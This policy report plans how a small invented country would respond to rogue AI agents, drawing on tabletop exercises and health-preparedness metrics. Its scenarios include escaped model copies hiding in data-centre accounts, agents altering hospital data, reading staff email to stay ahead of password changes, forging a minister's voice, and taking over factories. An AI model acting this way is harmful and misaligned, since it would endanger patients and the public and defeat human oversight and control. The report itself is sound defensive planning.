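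Damage from an AI agent may also be harder to notice than damage from ransomware. Encrypted files won't open, but a file in which an agent has changed a drug dose or a bank balance might look normal. To restore such a system, staff must compare it with older copies or paper records, which could take longer than decryption did in Ireland. If the agents can read staff email, they may learn which passwords technicians are about to change, so the invented country's recovery team plans its work on paper and by telephone.

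The comparison could be too pessimistic if all the agents run on their developer's servers, because the developer can then stop them everywhere at once and may have records of what they did. Each hospital would still have to check its own systems for stolen passwords and altered data, but it wouldn't have to fight off the agents at the same time.

### Telling the public when messages may be forged

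In November 2022 an attack took down government email in Vanuatu, a Pacific island country. By some accounts the trouble had begun a week earlier, but officials had blamed the weather. Lostri and Wood report that officials opened Gmail accounts or used their private email. That kept the government working, but anyone could have opened a similar account and posed as a minister. The government said little publicly about the attack, and people called for more openness.

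AI systems can now fake a minister's voice or email. The invented country therefore sends every household a printed card saying that genuine messages will appear on national radio every two hours, on noticeboards at pharmacies and police stations, and on a website hosted on a domestic server. Each bulletin has a number and gives the time of the next one, so listeners can spot an extra or missing one. No official message will ask for a password or a payment. People should check any instruction to leave home against a second channel, unless police or firefighters deliver it in person.

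The first bulletin goes out at 09:00 on Monday. It says that AI agents have attacked a neighbour's power grid, that nobody yet knows who is responsible, that the domestic grid is working, and that the power company has cut some connections as a precaution. It asks people to charge their phones and keep emergency lines free. Later bulletins leave out the order in which technicians will reconnect systems, because the agents might be following the announcements.

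If officials wait until they are certain before issuing a bulletin, forgers could publish false accounts first. But early bulletins will contain errors, so each correction gives the number of the bulletin it replaces. Telephone operators keep a list of rumours, and if several callers ask about an instruction the government never gave, officials deny it in the next bulletin.

The government should also warn people early if criminals or AI agents may have copied their data, because a fraudster who knows a patient's diagnosis can convincingly pose as a hospital. By August 2022, 15 months after the attack, Ireland's HSE had still not told the people whose data was stolen.

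### Food, medicine and power

Some services may have to stay disconnected long after the first 72 hours. Australia wants operators of critical infrastructure to be able to keep essential services running for three months while cut off from the internet and other networks, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *New guidance to help fortify Australia's critical infrastructure*. The Directorate also warns that operators will compete for fuel, chemicals and repair specialists in a crisis. It advises each operator to identify its most important customers and agree how much service they need, for example in megawatts.

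*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* treats food as probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. It claims no state has acted on this research. But Switzerland and Finland keep emergency stocks of food, fuel and medicines, and a smaller country could copy their approach.

| Supply | How an outage interrupts it | Reserve in the invented country |
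|---|---|---|
| Food | Shops can't order stock or take card payments | Two weeks of staple foods at wholesalers, paper order forms, and vouchers that shops can redeem later |
| Medicine | Pharmacies can't see prescriptions, and imports stop at customs | One month of insulin, dialysis supplies and other essential drugs, which hospitals use and replace so that they don't expire |
| Water | Pumps lose power, and treatment chemicals run out | Generators at the main pumping stations and one month of chemicals |
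| Power | Operators lose control of the grid, or have to shut parts of it down | Fuel for generators, and staff who can run substations by hand |

The amounts of fuel are manageable. Suppose the country's hospitals need 10 megawatts for essential equipment and their generators burn 0.27 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour. The generators would use 2,700 litres an hour, or about 65,000 a day. Two weeks' supply would be roughly 900,000 litres and cost about $1.1 million at $1.20 a litre, excluding tanks. Water pumps and telephone masts need their own supply. In a cold country, losing gas in winter could be more dangerous than losing electricity.

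A central fuel depot needs electricity for its pumps and someone to deliver the fuel. The country therefore keeps three days' diesel at each hospital and a generator at the depot. Civil protection tests the whole supply chain twice a year by sending out a tanker with a paper order. It also checks the medicine warehouses, because pharmacies could run out of medicine that is still in stock there if the electronic locks, refrigerators or stock lists depend on a foreign cloud service.

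## Testing the plan with exercises and measures

A country can test its fuel supply by checking whether a tanker arrives, but its decision-making is harder to test. Governments usually rehearse decisions in tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through a simulated crisis. Several recent exercises have dealt with AI, but most recorded what participants said they would do, not how quickly they could do it.

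### What the AI exercises found

RAND Europe held table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-round scenario. In the first round, criminals used a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had funded and promoted its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and harming a national asset. In the second round, a competing open-weight model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, so influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

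The players lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary run of cyberattacks, because nobody had agreed a threshold beforehand. They had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks. They also didn't know which essential systems were most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings.

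The scenario concerned criminal misuse, so not all of it applies to loss of control, when there may be no criminal to arrest and no account for the developer to close. Few countries without a frontier lab would have as much influence over the developer as the players had in the first round. Their position is closer to that of the players in the second round, which involved an open-weight model. The lessons about thresholds, independent testing, exposed infrastructure and getting information from developers still apply, because officials would have to deal with all four whether or not a human was behind the attack.

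A Canadian workshop discussed loss of control directly. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, brought about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives to Ottawa on 26 March 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, sets out five futures for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to a rogue superintelligence.

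The group that discussed the rogue superintelligence expected events to outpace official decisions. It considered destroying electronics with electromagnetic pulses, but recognised that this would cause mass starvation. Its other suggestions included stockpiles, networks with no outside connection and procedures that work without computers. One participant said such preparations would be useful in many other disasters, just as wheelchair ramps also help people with prams. In the closing session, participants asked for early warning and for measurable triggers, each tied to a response. The workshop produced good ideas, but nobody there had to find a telephone number or give an order, so it provides little evidence of how well Canada would respond.

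Smith and colleagues ran RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months from spring 2025. A total of 50 players acted as the American president's senior security advisers. In the first half of each two-hour session, the players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were taking over factories around the world.

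Players wanted to confront China if it had launched the attack, but they needed its help if the cause was a rogue AI. They therefore looked for actions that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure, but had no list of it and used the government's general list of critical sectors instead. In one session, players noted that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks needed to coordinate a response.

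Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former officials. The exercise therefore shows which gaps informed people notice, but it is weaker evidence of what American agencies would do. A participant in another American simulation, about a possible loss of control at a frontier lab, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025).

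In Malaysia, which hosts no frontier lab, the policy institute ISIS Malaysia and the American embassy organised an exercise in responding to a simulated four-week campaign of cyberattacks and disinformation. According to the institute's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia’s security sector* (2026), agencies responded well within their own areas but rarely worked together. Government coordination typically takes days or weeks, while the simulated attacks could spread within hours. Some participants didn't know what should follow an investigation, or whether its results had to go through the attorney-general's office.

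NATO teams had similar trouble in an exercise on AI-enabled attacks. The Washington-based Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) reports that the teams struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones, and that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". A small government has fewer ministries to coordinate, but it would depend more on partners in other time zones.

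### How health authorities measure preparedness

Health authorities have tried for years to measure preparedness, both by listing what a country has and by timing what it does. A Joint External Evaluation (JEE) takes the first approach. A country assesses itself in 19 technical areas, then outside experts visit and agree on scores from 1 to 5 with national specialists. In Vanuatu in June 2025, the visit took 11 experts a week, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities*.

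The 7-1-7 target takes the second approach. A country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible health authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions within seven days of notification. The actions are:

- start an investigation or send out a team
- analyse the outbreak and assess the risk
- confirm the cause in a laboratory
- begin treatment and infection control in health facilities
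- begin protective measures in affected communities
- inform and involve the public
- set up a way to coordinate the response.

In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) applied the target to 41 outbreaks and other health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Only 11 (27%) met all three parts. In 80% of events, officials started at least one response action within a day of notification, but they completed every action within a week in only 49%. The countries chose which events to review, so these percentages may not be typical.

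Timing each stage of an outbreak response can show where it slows down. When whooping cough broke out in Vanuatu's Tafea province in 2025, detection took 26 days, notification one day and the early response 24 days, according to Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge*. Training local health workers to recognise the disease might have saved weeks, while faster notification would have saved at most a day.

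### Whether the scores predicted COVID-19 deaths

Early studies found that countries with high preparedness scores did no better against COVID-19. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared deaths per million with countries' scores on the Joint External Evaluation (JEE) and the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which rates 195 countries from public information. The correlations were weak but positive, at 0.37 for the JEE and 0.31 for the GHS Index, so countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths.

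These results were partly misleading. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, note that countries with strong health systems count deaths more completely. Results also depend on when a study is done. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation between GHS scores and death rates in major EU countries and the United Kingdom was 0.52 early in the pandemic but −0.55 by July 2021, meaning that countries with higher scores then tended to have lower death rates.

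*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) compared countries' index scores with estimates of their excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, adjusted for age. Across 183 countries, higher scores went with lower mortality (correlation −0.39). But the researchers couldn't reproduce this result using estimates from the WHO or The Economist.

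Wealth may explain much of the remaining link. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries and found that the link weakened when they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. The only parts of the index that still had a clear link with lower mortality in 2021 were early detection and the "risk environment", which includes effective government and public trust.

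Ledesma and colleagues also tested the index's separate score for exercising response plans. Its correlation with mortality was only −0.12, which was not statistically significant, compared with −0.60 for government effectiveness. Holding an exercise is poor evidence that a country is ready. The result doesn't prove that exercises are useless, though, because public information may include little about how demanding an exercise was or whether anyone acted on its findings.

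Stoto and colleagues defend the scores as a way to find gaps, and argue that capacity is necessary but achieves little without leadership and trust. A dependency register and a set of emergency laws are useful in the same limited way, because they show what officials could use in an AI crisis but not whether they would use it in time.

### Having a plan and carrying it out

Bochner and colleagues asked officials what had delayed them, and they named 129 bottlenecks. Only one was an inadequate plan or risk assessment. Thirteen involved laboratory confirmation, 12 involved health workers who didn't recognise or suspect the disease, and 10 involved a lack of resources to start responding.

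In Zambia, 60% of cholera outbreaks met the full 7-1-7 target, compared with 33% for mpox and unfamiliar hazards, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026). In Thailand, none of the outbreaks in hotels met it. A government might have similar trouble with data centres and software resellers, which don't normally take part in emergency work. Most of the outbreaks studied involved known diseases, so a missing plan would probably cause more trouble in an AI crisis. A country can also plan for the wrong emergency, as Britain did with its influenza plan.

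The invented country adapts the target to hours and calls it 1-1-2. An operator has one hour to report a suspicious sign, the cyber agency has one hour to warn other operators, and affected services have two more hours to get their fallbacks working. The total of four hours matches the hospitals' tolerance.

The country times responses to real incidents in the same way, including minor ones. It starts with the June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, asking each hospital and bank when it noticed, whom it told and when it had a replacement working. Real incidents are a fairer test than exercises because nobody knows the date in advance, but they are too rare to test every part of the plan.

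### A one-day exercise

The country's exercise starts at 06:00, before most offices open. The officials who would lead in a real crisis take part, along with a data centre, a bank, the power company and one hospital. A few controllers who know the script deliver the events and record the times. Nobody tells the players whose model is involved, because they might not find out on the first day of a real crisis.

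Some parts of the exercise are carried out for real. Players make their calls on the telephones they would use in an emergency and begin each call with the word "exercise". The data centre suspends a test account. The hospital's laboratory works without its AI service for eight hours, while a doctor who isn't a player still sees the service's alerts and can stop the test if a patient is at risk.

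| Time | Event | What players don't know | Good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | The hospital reports an agent changing the priority of laboratory results | Whether it is the hospital's own AI service or an intruder | Declare a watch, isolate the agent and start manual work |
| 06:40 | A neighbouring country warns that copies of an escaped model are running in the data centre | Which account they are using | Warn operators and call the data centre |
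| 07:30 | The data centre identifies a suspicious account | The developer's emergency number will go unanswered | Call twice, then suspend the account |
| 09:30 | A second customer's servers contact hundreds of outside systems | The customer is a security company scanning its clients' systems | Check the customer's records before suspending it |
| 10:30 | A voice message from the health minister tells the hospital to reconnect the agent | The message is a fake | Check through another channel |
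| 11:30 | The harmful activity resumes from a new account | Whether there are more copies | Suspend the new account and call the minister |
| 13:00 | The developer calls back to say its model is secure | Whether it has checked | Ask for evidence and keep the restrictions |
| 14:00 | The laboratory restarts its AI service | – | Compare records and agree what to fix |

The unanswered call to the developer tests whether officials can act without it. Some will want to wait, because suspending the wrong customer could be embarrassing and expensive. The false alarm at 09:30 tests for the opposite mistake, because players may be too ready to order another suspension after the first.

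### Scoring an invented result

The controllers set the passing standards before the exercise, so that nobody can lower them afterwards. The country's first attempt might go like this:

| Measure | Standard | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare a watch after the first report | 15 minutes | 9 minutes | Yes |
| Reach someone at the data centre who can suspend an account | 15 minutes | 48 minutes | No |
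| Warn all 20 essential services | 60 minutes | 14 warned in 60 minutes | No |
| Go ahead without the developer | 20 minutes after the first call | 70 minutes | No |
| Suspend the test account after the order | 60 minutes | 35 minutes | Yes |
| Handle the false alarm | No suspension, or one lifted within 30 minutes | No suspension | Yes |
| Reject the fake message | Nobody obeys it | Nobody obeyed it | Yes |
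| Run the laboratory without AI | Able to last 24 hours with no result waiting over four hours | Able to last about five hours | No |

The country passed four of eight measures, but the total isn't very useful, because rejecting a fake message doesn't make up for a laboratory that falls behind. The timeline is more useful. The data centre suspended the account at 09:15, two hours and 35 minutes after the neighbour's warning. Officials spent 70 of those minutes waiting for the developer and 48 trying to reach the data centre.

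The laboratory receives 50 results an hour. In the exercise, six people took over from the AI service. The plan allowed six minutes for each result, but they needed ten, so they handled only 36 an hour. They also took two hours to start. A result that arrives *t* hours into the outage therefore waits 2 + *t* × (50/36 − 1) hours, which reaches four hours when *t* is about 5.1. The exercise ended before any result had waited that long, but a real outage might last long enough for that to happen.

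Poor contact information caused three of the four failures. The data centre's first contact had left the company, and the list for six essential services gave office numbers that nobody answered before 08:00. The laboratory staff were slow because they had to look up each doctor's number in an online directory. The country should fix its contact lists first. One person could update them within a week and print a directory for the laboratory. If that cut the time for each result to seven minutes, the six people could handle 51 results an hour and just keep up.

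The plan required the cyber agency to call the data centre every month, but the agency had made no calls since the spring. Someone who checked only the written plan would have found nothing wrong.

Next, the head of the cyber agency should write a rule that officials go ahead with a suspension after two unanswered calls or 20 minutes, whichever comes first. The rule costs nothing, but it will work only if she accepts that some suspensions will be mistaken and promises to support the duty officer when that happens.

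One good result could be luck. If the data centre's contact misses one call in five, the agency still has about a 51% chance of getting through three times in a row (0.8³), but only about a 7% chance of getting through 12 times in a row (0.8¹²). A year of monthly calls therefore gives much better evidence of the contact's reliability than an annual exercise does.

### How exercises mislead

The people who wrote a plan often write the exercise that tests it too, and may leave out events the plan can't handle. Rear Admiral Fadhil Abdul Rahman, who heads cyber defence in Malaysia's armed forces, warned the players there that "too comfortable" a scenario would prepare them for an ideal world. The invented country asks a neighbour's cyber agency to write the script and keeps it secret from the players.

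An exercise can also make a government look less prepared than it is. ISIS Malaysia acknowledges that its players may have worked separately to stay in their assigned roles, and that a shortage of time limited how flexibly they could respond. Controllers should therefore ask players afterwards why they didn't call another agency. Not having the number is a real problem, but if players thought the exercise rules forbade the call, the problem may lie in the exercise.

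AI companies are often absent from exercises. The Robot Insurgency exercise's table of players has no category for them, although the players concluded that they would need these companies' help. Large customers can get companies to attend. In April 2026, 14 senior executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined an exercise on using AI agents for cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). A small country might have to ask an official to play the developer, and that official will probably be more helpful than a real company with its lawyers present. The country can at least require data centres on its territory to take part as a condition of their licences.

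The findings from an exercise can end up in a document that nobody acts on. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that their players wanted, but name no agency to develop them and set no deadlines. That is reasonable in a research paper, but a government's own review needs to name an agency and set deadlines. In the five countries it studied, the 7-1-7 Alliance found a dedicated government champion wherever there had been meaningful progress. The Alliance promotes the 7-1-7 target, so it isn't a neutral judge, but making someone responsible for the fixes takes few resources.

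The invented country gives each fix an owner, a deadline and a retest date, and sends the list to a parliamentary committee. Even if the owner sends in a new contact list, the data-centre item stays open until the cyber agency has called at an unannounced hour and reached someone who can suspend an account within 15 minutes.
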